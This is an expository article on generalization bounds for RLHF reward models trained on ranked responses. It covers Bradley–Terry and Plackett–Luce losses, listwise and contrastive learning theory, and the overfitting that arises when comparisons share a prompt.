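# Generalization bounds for reward models trained on ranked responses

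## Ranked responses, reward models and what a generalization bound promises

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a stand-in for human judgement. Another network, the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. Nobody can write down the right scores in advance, so developers fit the reward model to comparisons, in which an annotator ranks two or more responses to the same prompt.

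After training, the reward model scores far more responses than any annotator ever saw. A generalization bound is a theorem stating that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the training data, the model's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than a stated amount. Most such bounds assume that the training examples are independent and that their labels come from one stable source. Ranked responses may violate both assumptions. A single ranking of six responses yields fifteen comparisons of the same six texts by the same person, and a different person might have ordered them differently.

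### How the data arise

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, formally describe the process. Someone draws a prompt x from a fixed distribution and samples K responses to it from existing language models. One annotator ranks the responses from best to worst. The prompt, its responses and the ranking make up a ranked list, and the developer collects N of these lists. The developer then takes a pre-trained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single score r(x, y) for a response y, and adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the rankings as closely as possible.

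*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine responses to rank at a time, mainly to collect comparisons faster. The reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts. Our running example is a dataset of about that size, with N = 30,000 distinct prompts and K = 6 responses each. Every prompt gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so the dataset has 450,000 pairs, built from 180,000 responses that each appear in five pairs.

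Human annotators still usually compare responses in pairs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common way to collect preferences as a graded scale, typically running from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers usually reduce to a win or a loss before training. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which covers how language-model agents handle private information, has two reference responses per prompt, judged by two to six annotators. Longer rankings have become easy to collect where a model does the judging. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, point out that people may struggle to rank several candidates when the differences are subtle, whereas a vision-language model can rank them in one query without fatigue. They had one rank three to five images of a robot's progress at a time. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026),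 in *From Constitutions to Control*, gave a language model the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked it to pick the response that fitted best. They then removed that response and asked again, repeating this until they had a complete ranking.

Many training sets mix the two formats. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses five collections. The general-chat collection has four responses per prompt, the mathematics collection has two to eight, and the other three have pairs. The chat and mathematics collections supplied 30,241 of the 43,201 training prompts, so the running example is about the size of a current research dataset. People still rank longer lists for testing. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for long research reports, annotators ranked reports independently,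 discussed inconsistencies, and discarded the cases on which they could not agree. The resulting test is clean but leaves out the hardest disagreements.

### From rankings to a loss

To fit scores to rankings, one needs an assumption about how scores produce rankings. For pairs the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An equivalent form, often easier to work with, gives each response the weight w = exp(r(x, y)), so that y beats y′ with probability w/(w + w′). These probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change them, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the reward.

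The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. The annotator picks the best of all K responses with probability proportional to its weight, sets it aside, picks the best of those remaining in the same way, and continues to the end. (Gaebler's team had their language model follow this routine literally, though nothing guarantees that its choices had softmax probabilities.) With the responses numbered from best to worst,

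P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) × w₂/(w₂ + … + w_K) × … × w_{K−1}/(w_{K−1} + w_K).

When K = 2, only one factor remains, and it is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) compares the two formulas and notes that the longer one, like Bradley–Terry, doesn't change when the same constant is added to every reward.

Suppose three responses A, B and C have scores log 4 ≈ 1.39, log 2 ≈ 0.69 and 0, so that their weights are 4, 2 and 1. The annotator puts A first with probability 4/7, and then picks B over C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.38, while the reverse has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21, or about 0.05. Three of the six orderings place A above B, and their probabilities (8/21, 4/21 and 2/21) add up to 2/3. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability directly, as 4/(4 + 2).

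Training minimizes a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the count of mistakes. One option is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability, here −log(8/21) ≈ 0.97. The other is to break the ranking into its pairs and average the Bradley–Terry losses:

ℓ(r; list) = 2/(K(K−1)) × Σ −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in the list, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other. For A, B, C the pair probabilities are 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, and the average loss is about 0.34. The training loss is the mean of ℓ over the N lists. Ouyang's team used this version, and kept each prompt's pairs together in one batch after a model trained on shuffled pairs had overfitted.

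The comparisons from one ranking are not independent, but the all-pairs loss treats them as if they were. Three independent coin flips with the probabilities above would produce the pattern A over B, A over C, B over C with probability 16/45, a little under the true 8/21. With probability 8/45 they would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. For six responses, the fifteen pairs allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of winners, but only 720 of those are rankings. Treating the pairs as fifteen independent observations per prompt is therefore overcounting, though how much it overcounts is an open question.

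### The standard bound

The population risk L(r) is the expected loss of a reward model r on a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the training data. The generalization gap is L(r) minus the average training loss. For one reward function fixed in advance, the gap is easy to control because the training loss is an average of n independent terms with mean L(r). But developers choose the reward model for its low training loss, which favours candidates that fit chance features of the sample. A bound therefore has to cover the largest gap over every function training could have picked.

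Rademacher complexity measures how much room for accident a class of functions leaves. In the definition that the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives, one attaches a random sign εᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, to each of n examples zᵢ, and asks how well the best function in the class F can line up with the signs:

R_n(F) = E sup_f (1/n)(ε₁f(z₁) + … + ε_n f(z_n)).

Here sup_f means the largest value over all f in F. A class with a single function has complexity zero, since the signs cancel on average. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs with outputs of ±B has complexity B, and more data does not reduce it. For a reward model, f is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

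Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work the standard theorem out for Bradley–Terry reward models and n independent pairs. Let r̂ be the function with the lowest training loss and r° the one with the lowest population risk, the best-fitting reward. If no single loss can exceed C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

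L(r̂) − L(r°) ≤ 4R_n(F) + C√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

The left side measures how much worse the reward model does because it was trained on a sample instead of the whole population. On the right, the complexity term accounts for searching a large class, and the other term accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, where δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The constant C depends on how far apart scores can lie. If they stay between −B and B, then C = log(1 + e^(2B)). The generalization gap itself is at most half of the right side.

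The proof takes three steps. First, replacing one pair changes the training loss by at most C/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions of independent variables, keeps the worst gap close to its expected value with high probability. Second, the proof replaces the unseen population with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Exchanging a real pair with its imaginary counterpart leaves the distribution unchanged, so the proof can introduce random signs, which bring in the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Third, the logistic loss changes no faster than the score difference (its Lipschitz constant is 1), so the complexity of the losses is at most that of the score differences. The first two steps require independent pairs, so neither applies directly when pairs share a prompt.

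The simplest reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. If its weights and features are scaled so that scores stay between −1 and 1, a textbook calculation gives R_n(F) ≤ 2/√n, and C is about 2.13. With one pair from each of the 30,000 prompts, so that the pairs are independent, and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is at most 0.046 and the other term is 0.033, for a total of 0.08. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the bound is small enough to be informative. Counting all 450,000 pairs as independent would shrink the total by a factor of √15 ≈ 3.9, to 0.02. Some of that improvement may be real, but this theorem cannot establish it.

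### Four quantities a bound can be about

Ackermann's theorem concerns the surrogate loss, which training minimizes. This loss is the easiest to analyze theoretically, but few people care about it for its own sake.

The share of misordered pairs is closer to what practitioners report. *VRM* (2026) defines it as the probability that the preferred response scores no higher than the rejected one. *TIGER* (2026), which trains reward models on individual researchers' ratings of research ideas, reports its complement, the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by the number of eligible pairs. A bound on the loss also bounds the misordered share, because every misordered pair has a loss of at least log 2, so the share is at most L(r)/log 2. This bound is loose. On the science and coding pairs in Lee's test data, an ordinary scalar reward model had an average loss of 0.436, which guarantees only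 that it misorders no more than 63% of pairs, while its rank correlation of 0.600 implies that it misordered about 20%. The loss has to fall below 0.35 before the bound guarantees that fewer than half of the pairs are misordered.

A third target is the distance to the true reward. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), with d known features φ, and show that the estimate θ̂ satisfies

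‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The matrix Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the compared pairs, where z is the difference between the two feature vectors. The left side is therefore the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences on those pairs. It does not include errors in directions along which no compared pair differs. On the compared pairs, though, a bound on this error is a stronger guarantee than correct ordering, because multiplying every true score by ten would keep every pair in order but make every difference wrong by a factor of ten.

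A developer ultimately wants to bound regret, the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one. None of the other quantities controls regret without further conditions. The average error over training pairs can be small even when a few responses have scores that are far too high, and a policy optimized for high scores will favor those responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy that picks the top-scoring response can fail this way even as the reward estimate converges.

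### What the standard bound assumes

The theorem and most of its relatives rest on four premises, and rankings of responses strain every one of them.

The examples have to be independent. Ackermann and colleagues assume this, as do *VRM* and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the running example, pairs share prompts, responses and annotators. If 40 people divided the work evenly, each ranked 750 lists, and an annotator's taste for long answers or bullet points would affect all 750.

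The labels have to follow one preference model. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so if annotators prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition under which Bradley–Terry scores can match the preferences exactly, and shows that otherwise training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Suppose that annotators instead split evenly between A and C, and that all three pairs are equally common. The closest approximation gives A a 56% chance against B and a 61% chance against C, when the true figures are 67% and 50%. The bound on L(r̂) − L(r°) still holds, because it compares r̂ with the best available fit rather than the truth, but a bound on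 the distance to the true reward is meaningless, since no true reward of that form exists.

The function class must have limited capacity. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives the standard example of such a class, a new linear layer on a frozen language model. Ouyang's team instead trained a network with 6 billion parameters. A larger network can come closer to the true preferences, but *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the Rademacher term can grow as the network gets larger. If the network can match nearly any pattern of signs on the training pairs, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it still holds but rules nothing out.

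Finally, the test data must come from the same distribution as the training data. Changing the annotators violates this condition slightly. When Ouyang's team trained on four groups of annotators and tested on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose judgements were in the training data. Changing the policy can violate it severely, because annotators rank responses from the model before reinforcement learning, and the reward model must then score responses from the changed policy. Ackermann and colleagues show that the reward that best fits the old responses is generally not the best for the new ones, and that the resulting loss remains even with unlimited comparisons of the old responses.

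## Bounds for ranking and contrastive losses when the lists are independent

One way to get the independent examples that the standard bound needs is to treat the whole ranked list as a single example. If prompts arrive independently, each with its own responses and its own annotator, then the lists are independent of one another, however closely the pairs inside a list are related. The theorem then applies with n = N. (Real datasets fall short of this, because a few dozen annotators rank all the lists.)

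The loss of a list is more complicated than a pairwise loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, but the loss of a list depends on K scores at once, and a proof has to control all of them. It is not obvious that the bound stays useful as K grows. Researchers in information retrieval met this problem first, because a search engine ranks documents for a query much as an annotator ranks responses to a prompt. Search lists often contain 100 to 1,000 documents.

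### Early bounds for whole lists

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Generalization Analysis of Listwise Learning-to-Rank Algorithms*, treated a query, its documents and their correct order as one random draw, and proved bounds for three losses. One of them, ListMLE, is the Plackett–Luce negative log-likelihood if each response's weight is the exponential of its score. For linear scoring functions whose scores stay between −B and B, their result then becomes

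generalization gap ≤ 8B e^(2B) / ((log K + 2B)√N) + √(2 log(2/δ)/N).

The right side shrinks as K grows because Lan and colleagues first divide the loss by K(log K + 2B), so that it lies between 0 and 1. Without that division, the bound on the summed loss grows in proportion to K, and the bound on the average loss per stage hardly depends on K. The bounds for their other two losses are worse. ListNet compares two probability distributions over all K! orderings, and its bound has an extra factor of K!, which is 720 for six responses. The bound for RankCosine, which compares two score vectors by the angle between them, grows as √K.

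For reward models, the factor e^(2B), which is about 22,000 when B = 5, loosens the bound more than any of these. It appears because the proof handles the logarithm and the exponential in the Plackett–Luce formula separately, and each can have a slope as large as e^B. Their composition changes much more slowly. For example, if every score rises by 0.1, the logarithm of the summed exponentials rises by exactly 0.1.

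Chapelle and Wu found a more general bound in 2010. Tewari and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Generalization error bounds for learning to rank*, restate it as follows. Let G₂ be the Lipschitz constant of the list loss when the Euclidean norm measures changes in the K scores. Then, with high probability and for every linear scoring function with scores between −B and B, the generalization gap is at most

3G₂B√(K/N)

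plus a term of order 1/√N for the chance of an unlucky sample. The exponential has gone, but √K has come in. A proof of this kind replaces the single random sign attached to each list with K signs, one for each response. The noise from NK random terms adds up to about √(NK), and dividing by N leaves √(K/N).

### Measuring score changes by the largest one

Tewari and Chaudhuri doubted that the √K was necessary, because the same weight vector scores every response, so longer lists add outputs but no parameters. They proved that if reordering the items in a list always reorders their scores in the same way, a linear scoring rule must apply one weight vector to each item and add the same shift to every score, which doesn't affect the ranking.

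They traced the √K to the choice of norm. Suppose every score in a list is wrong by 0.1. The Euclidean norm of the error is 0.1√K, which grows with the length of the list, while the maximum norm, the largest single error, stays at 0.1. If the change in the loss also stays the same however long the list is, the Euclidean norm overstates how much the scores can affect the loss.

The key step in their proof is short. Let g be the gradient of the list loss with respect to the K scores, so that g_j is the rate at which the loss changes with the score of response j. The scores are linear in the weights w, with features φ(x, y_j). By the chain rule and the triangle inequality,

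‖∇_w ℓ‖₂ = ‖Σ_j g_j φ(x, y_j)‖₂ ≤ Σ_j |g_j| ‖φ(x, y_j)‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ × max_j ‖φ(x, y_j)‖₂.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the g_j. Its largest possible value equals the Lipschitz constant G of the loss in the maximum norm. The list length K appears nowhere else, so it matters only if G depends on K.

To turn this into a bound, Tewari and Chaudhuri analyse online gradient descent. The algorithm goes through the lists once and, after each list, moves the weights a small step against the gradient. At the end it returns the average of all the weight vectors it has passed through. If the loss is convex in the weights, a standard result limits how far its total loss over the pass can exceed that of any fixed weight vector within the norm limit. With the best step size the difference is at most GB√(2N), where B is now the weight limit times the largest feature norm. The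 weights that meet list i depend only on earlier lists, so list i is unseen data for them, and the average loss along the way is an unbiased estimate of the average population risk. By convexity, the averaged weights w̄ do at least as well as that average. Hence, for every w within the limit,

E[L(w̄)] − L(w) ≤ GB√(2/N).

They show that G is at most 2 for any list length with the simpler version of ListNet used in practice, which compares only the probabilities of being ranked first. For RankSVM, which adds up a hinge loss over all pairs, G grows as K². They suggest this may help explain why ListNet has performed better in experiments.

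The explanation is doubtful. RankSVM's constant grows because its loss is a sum over K(K−1)/2 pairs, and the loss grows at the same rate. If all lists have the same length, dividing by the number of pairs leaves the ordering of candidate models unchanged and reduces the constant to at most 2. Summing instead of averaging matters only when lengths vary, because a ranking of nine responses, with 36 pairs, then has six times the influence of a ranking of four, with six pairs.

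### Constants for reward-model losses

The Plackett–Luce loss is a sum over K − 1 stages, one for each choice the annotator makes. The loss at each stage is the logarithm of the sum of the remaining responses' exponentiated scores, minus the score of the chosen response. If the model gives the chosen response probability p, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − 1 for that response, the model's probability for each other remaining response, and zero for responses already ranked. Its ℓ1 norm is (1 − p) + (1 − p) = 2(1 − p), which is at most 2.

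In the earlier example, A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, and the annotator ranks them in that order. The gradient is (−3/7, 2/7, 1/7) at the first stage and (0, −1/3, 1/3) at the second, with ℓ1 norms 6/7 and 2/3. The two gradients add to (−3/7, −1/21, 10/21), which has norm 20/21. This is well below 32/21, the sum of the two norms, because the entries for B almost cancel.

The summed loss therefore has a constant of at most 2(K − 1), or 10 for six responses, and the average over stages has a constant of at most 2. Neither bound can be improved. If the response that the annotator ranked last has by far the highest score, every stage pushes that score down, so no terms cancel and the norm comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

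For the pair-averaged logistic loss, each pair contributes a gradient of −(1 − σ) for the winner and 1 − σ for the loser, where σ is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Each pair's gradient has ℓ1 norm at most 2, so their average does too. This bound can be tightened, because moving every score up or down by t changes a pair's score difference by 2t if its two scores move in opposite directions and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With six responses, at most 3 × 3 = 9 of the fifteen pairs can have scores that move in opposite directions, so the average gradient has ℓ1 norm at most 2 × 9/15 = 1.2. This bound falls towards 1 as lists get longer.

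Now take the running example, with N = 30,000 lists of K = 6 responses, and train a linear head on a frozen language model. Let the weight norm times the feature norm be 5, so that scores lie between −5 and 5 and the model can express odds of up to 22,000 to one between two responses. For the stage-averaged Plackett–Luce loss,

GB√(2/N) = 2 × 5 × √(2/30,000) ≈ 0.08 nats,

where a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. A model that scores all responses equally loses log(720)/5 ≈ 1.32 nats per stage, so 0.08 is a small excess. With the pair-averaged loss and its sharper constant, the figure is 0.05, against log 2 ≈ 0.69 for equal scores.

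These figures apply to the averaged weights from a single pass of online gradient descent with a prescribed step size, when the loss is convex in the weights and the lists are independent draws from one distribution. The comparison is with the best linear head within the norm limit, which may itself be poor. The figure of 0.08 is an average over all the datasets the developer might have collected, so the result for a particular dataset can be worse. The theorem gives no guarantee for a developer who trains the whole network, makes several passes or uses the final weights instead of the average.

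Tewari and Chaudhuri have two further results with wider scope. One covers the minimizer of the training loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, if the penalty has a prescribed strength. The other covers every linear head at once, however the developer trained it, and allows nonconvex losses, but its bound has extra logarithmic factors.

The pair-averaged loss also allows a more direct argument that needs no special norm. Taking the best and second-best response from every list gives N pairs, which are independent because no two come from the same list. The same holds for each of the fifteen combinations of ranks. The Rademacher complexity of an average is at most the average of the complexities (Lan and colleagues rely on the same property), so the complexity of the list loss is no more than that of score differences on N independent pairs. The theorem of Ackermann and colleagues then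 applies with n = N and with all fifteen pairs from each list in the training loss. Using all the pairs gives the same guarantee as using one pair per prompt, though longer rankings may well carry more information than this bound reflects.

The table compares the results for the running example.

| Bound | Loss | Covers | Limits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Plackett–Luce, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | every linear head | generalization gap, with 95% probability | 431 |
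| Chapelle and Wu | Plackett–Luce, stage average | every linear head | generalization gap, leading term | 0.30 |
| Tewari and Chaudhuri, one pass | Plackett–Luce, stage average | averaged weights from online gradient descent | expected excess loss | 0.08 |
| Tewari and Chaudhuri, penalized | Plackett–Luce, stage average | minimizer with a prescribed penalty | expected excess loss | 0.17 |
| Tewari and Chaudhuri, uniform | Plackett–Luce, stage average | every linear head | generalization gap, leading term | 20 |
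| Rank by rank | logistic, pair average | minimizer of the training loss | excess loss, with 95% probability | 0.39 |

Two of these bounds are vacuous. The bound of Lan and colleagues is 431, although the scaled loss is at most 1, and it is this large only because of the exponential factor. With scores between −1 and 1, the bound would be 0.11, which is informative because equal scores give a scaled loss of 0.29.

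The uniform bound without √K also gives no useful guarantee here. Tewari and Chaudhuri describe the hidden factors as small, but the logarithms and a leading constant of 10 bring the bound to about 20 nats, while the stage-averaged loss can't exceed about 11. Reducing the bound below 0.1 would take more than ten billion lists. Chapelle and Wu's older bound has a worse dependence on K but is nearly seventy times smaller here, and it would remain smaller unless the lists had tens of thousands of responses.

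The figures can also shrink for comparison losses because the entries of the gradient add up to zero. Subtracting the same vector from all the features in a list therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the feature norm in B can be the distance of each response's features from a centre shared by the whole list. Responses to one prompt usually have much in common, and subtracting the centre removes what their features share.

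### One positive and k negatives

A second body of theory studies almost the same loss for a different purpose. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent texts or images as vectors, so that related items end up close together. Each training example is a tuple with an anchor x, a related item called the positive, and k other items called negatives. The network computes a similarity between the anchor and each item, usually the inner product of their vectors. If s⁺ is the similarity to the positive and s₁, …, s_k are the similarities to the negatives, the usual loss is

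log(1 + Σ_i exp(s_i − s⁺)) = −log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ_i exp(s_i)) ).

The right side is the negative log-probability that a Plackett–Luce annotator picks the positive first out of K = k + 1 items, so the contrastive loss is the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss. The Plackett–Luce loss for a full ranking of K responses is the sum of K − 1 contrastive losses, with K − 1 negatives at the first stage and one at the last. For A, B and C, the two losses are log(7/4) ≈ 0.56 with two negatives and log(3/2) ≈ 0.41 with one, and they add up to the 0.97 computed earlier.

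*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the first widely used bound. Its main term is proportional to √k times the complexity of the representations, divided by the number of tuples. The √k arises because the anchor's vector appears in all k differences between similarities, so a small change in it changes all of them at once.

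Later papers describe this theorem differently. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the rate as √(k/N), leaving out the dependence on the function class. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that the complexity term covers k + 2 items per tuple and so typically grows as √k, which makes the whole bound linear in k, of order k√(d/N) for vectors with d coordinates. With 65,536 negatives, the number used in one well-known image model, this bound would exclude nothing until there were more than four billion times d tuples.

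Lei and colleagues reduce the dependence on the number of negatives, k, to logarithmic factors, using an idea that Tewari and Chaudhuri had applied to search. The logistic contrastive loss has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to the maximum norm on the k differences s⁺ − s_i. This agrees with the constant of 2 for a Plackett–Luce stage, which is measured on the scores themselves, because changing each score by up to t can change a difference by up to 2t. Approximating every difference to within ε therefore approximates the loss to within ε, so they expand the N tuples into Nk triples of anchor, positive and negative, and measure the complexity of the similarities on that larger set.

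Tewari and Chaudhuri also prove faster rates, of order 1/N instead of 1/√N, when the loss can be brought close to zero, as do Lei and colleagues. The loss can rarely be brought that low on human rankings. In the example with A, B and C, the annotator's choices are random, so even the true scores have an expected loss of 1.55 nats per ranking, not far below the 1.79 for pure guessing.

### From class labels to ranked responses

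The generalization step applies unchanged to reward models. It requires independent tuples drawn from one distribution and a bounded, Lipschitz loss. It does not depend on why one item is the positive, so an annotator's choice can replace a class label. Reward models are the easier case because they output one score per response, whereas a contrastive network outputs a d-dimensional vector, which adds a factor of √d. Independence is a strong condition in both fields. Nong and Ledent (2025) observe in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* that developers usually build contrastive tuples by reusing a fixed pool of labelled items.

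The main theorem of Arora and colleagues does not apply to ranked responses. It shows that a low contrastive loss leads to accurate linear classifiers, averaged over many classification tasks. They assume that the data come from hidden classes, that the anchor and the positive are drawn independently from the same class, and that negatives are drawn from the whole population. The proof then replaces individual items with the average vector of their class. Ranked responses have no such classes, and the best response is selected by comparison with the others in its list, not drawn from a fixed population of good responses. A mediocre response will often be the better of two but seldom the best of nine, so changing K changes which responses become positives, and therefore changes the population risk.

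Arora and colleagues also warn that too many negatives can do harm. A negative sometimes belongs to the same class as the anchor, and the loss then pushes apart two items that should be close. With 100 equally common classes, the chance of at least one such collision is 4% for four negatives and 63% for a hundred. In their experiments on images and Wikipedia sentences, extra negatives stopped helping after a point. Ranking responses doesn't produce such collisions. The nearest equivalent is a pair of almost equally good responses, whose order is close to a coin flip. This adds noise, but if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, it doesn't push the scores in the wrong direction, because nearly equal scores fit such a pair best.

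More recent work reaches the opposite conclusion about negatives because it uses a different population risk. In *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of order 1/k + 1/√N for tuples whose k negatives are sampled separately for each anchor. The bound improves with k, as practice suggests it should. Their population risk compares the positive with the average over all possible negatives, and the 1/k term is the error from estimating that average with k samples. Lei and colleagues instead bound the gap for a loss that uses k negatives in both training and the population, so the two results do not conflict.

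The improvement with k has no direct counterpart for ranked responses, because it requires negatives drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the losing responses in a ranking are those that were worse than the winner. The Plackett–Luce model also assigns a probability to a choice among six responses, and the reward model can fit that probability directly, so this choice is not an approximation to a choice among infinitely many.

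Dependence on k matters much less for reward models than for contrastive learning, where the image models SimCLR and CLIP used up to 8,192 and 32,768 negatives, respectively. With the four to nine responses that Ouyang's team used, √K lies between 2 and 3, and removing it can make the bound larger overall. If N = 30,000, k = 5 and the representation vectors have length 1, the leading term in the bound of Lei and colleagues is over 100 nats, while a uniform guess among six responses has a loss of 1.79 nats. Their theorem shows how the gap scales with k, but the bound is too large to be useful at this sample size.

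### Scoring functions that are not linear

Part of the linear argument also holds for a neural network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the list loss with respect to the network's weights is still a sum over responses, with each g_j multiplying the gradient of that response's score. Its norm is at most ‖g‖₁ times the largest norm of those score gradients, with no factor of K. But the guarantee for online gradient descent also requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which it isn't for a network with hidden layers.

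The argument uses covering numbers instead of convexity. A cover at scale ε is a finite set of functions such that every reward function in the class agrees with one of them to within ε on all NK responses in the dataset. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. If two reward functions agree to within ε on these responses, their losses on any list differ by at most Gε, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the maximum norm. A cover of the reward functions at scale ε therefore gives a cover of the losses on the N lists at scale Gε.

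Tewari and Chaudhuri prove this step for linear functions, but it works for any reward function. Linearity comes in only afterwards, when they insert a known result for linear functions: the base-2 logarithm of the covering number is at most about

(G²B²/ε²) × log₂(2KN + 1).

The list length now appears only inside a logarithm, so in the running example, going from 6 responses per list to 600 would raise this expression by about 36%. Summing the contributions from all scales ε then gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the losses. This step also introduces the constant of 10 and a further logarithm, which lead to the 20 nats in the table.

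Lei and colleagues express the same tradeoff in terms of Rademacher complexity. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the complexity of the loss on N tuples is at most √k times the worst-case complexity of the similarities on Nk triples. For many function classes, including linear functions and networks with bounded weight norms, complexity falls as one over the square root of the number of points. Having k times as many points then divides the complexity by √k, which cancels the √k in the bound. The factors don't cancel for a network that can match any pattern of signs on the whole dataset, because its complexity doesn't fall as points are added.

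For a network, a covering bound for networks replaces the linear one. Lei and colleagues' version for deep networks multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) improves on this by covering the network's outputs on an auxiliary dataset that contains every item from every tuple. The network term then depends on spectral norms, which measure the most a layer can stretch a vector and are never larger than Frobenius norms. The number of negatives enters at most logarithmically, and not at all in a further bound that counts parameters, so the size of the bound depends almost entirely on the network term and on N.

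## Comparisons that share a prompt, a response or an annotator

When OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT in 2022, the dependence between comparisons from one ranking caused overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass, even though no pair was repeated. They then made all the pairs from one prompt a single batch element, so that these pairs contributed to the same weight update. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy and loss on validation data improved markedly. Training also took less computation, because the network processed each response once instead of once for every comparison.

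They attribute the overfitting to repetition. In a shuffled dataset, each response in a ranking of K can be used in K − 1 separate weight updates, or five in the running example. The model already tended to overfit after one pass, so training on the same text five times within a pass was harmful in much the same way as making several passes.

The one-pass guarantee of Tewari and Chaudhuri fails here too. Their proof requires each training example to be independent of the weights it is used to update. After shuffling, only the first pair from each prompt meets this condition, which is 30,000 of the 450,000 pairs. The other 420,000 involve a prompt that has already changed the weights, so the losses on them don't give an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. Putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch restores the condition. Bounds that cover every function in a class don't distinguish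 the two procedures, because both minimize the same training loss when the lists have equal length.

### Repetition or too few comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, instead attribute overfitting to responses that annotators rarely compare. Suppose three responses have true scores 1, 0 and 0, and annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. Under Bradley–Terry, the first beats the third with probability 0.73. Whichever response wins that single comparison, the training loss keeps falling as its learned score rises further above the other's, so minimizing the loss drives the gap to infinity. With probability 0.27, the gap favours the wrong response.

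They prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-response problem like this one in which, with probability at least 0.09, the population risk exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. The result requires unbounded scores. If scores are limited to between −5 and 5, a wrong outcome in the example adds less than 0.01 to the population risk, because only about one comparison in a thousand involves the third response. But a policy that picks the top-scoring response would still pick the wrong one.

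Every response in an ordinary ranking is like that third response. It appears in five comparisons, but all five come from one judgement. Since a ranking contains no cycles, a flexible enough network can fit all fifteen pairs with arbitrarily wide gaps between the scores. Zhu and colleagues also show why stopping early helps. After one gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses), so the score of a response with few comparisons can't move far.

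After each training pass, their remedy moves every label part of the way from 0 or 1 towards the probability the current model predicts. For pairs with many comparisons, the scores settle before the labels have moved much. For rare pairs, the labels move close to one half before the scores have grown. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss with smoothed labels kept falling until it converged. A larger reward model had generated the labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain the overfitting.

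The experiment doesn't settle what went wrong at OpenAI. Softer labels should also help if the problem is repetition, because they make each repeated example change the weights less. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute alongside the variance they analyse.

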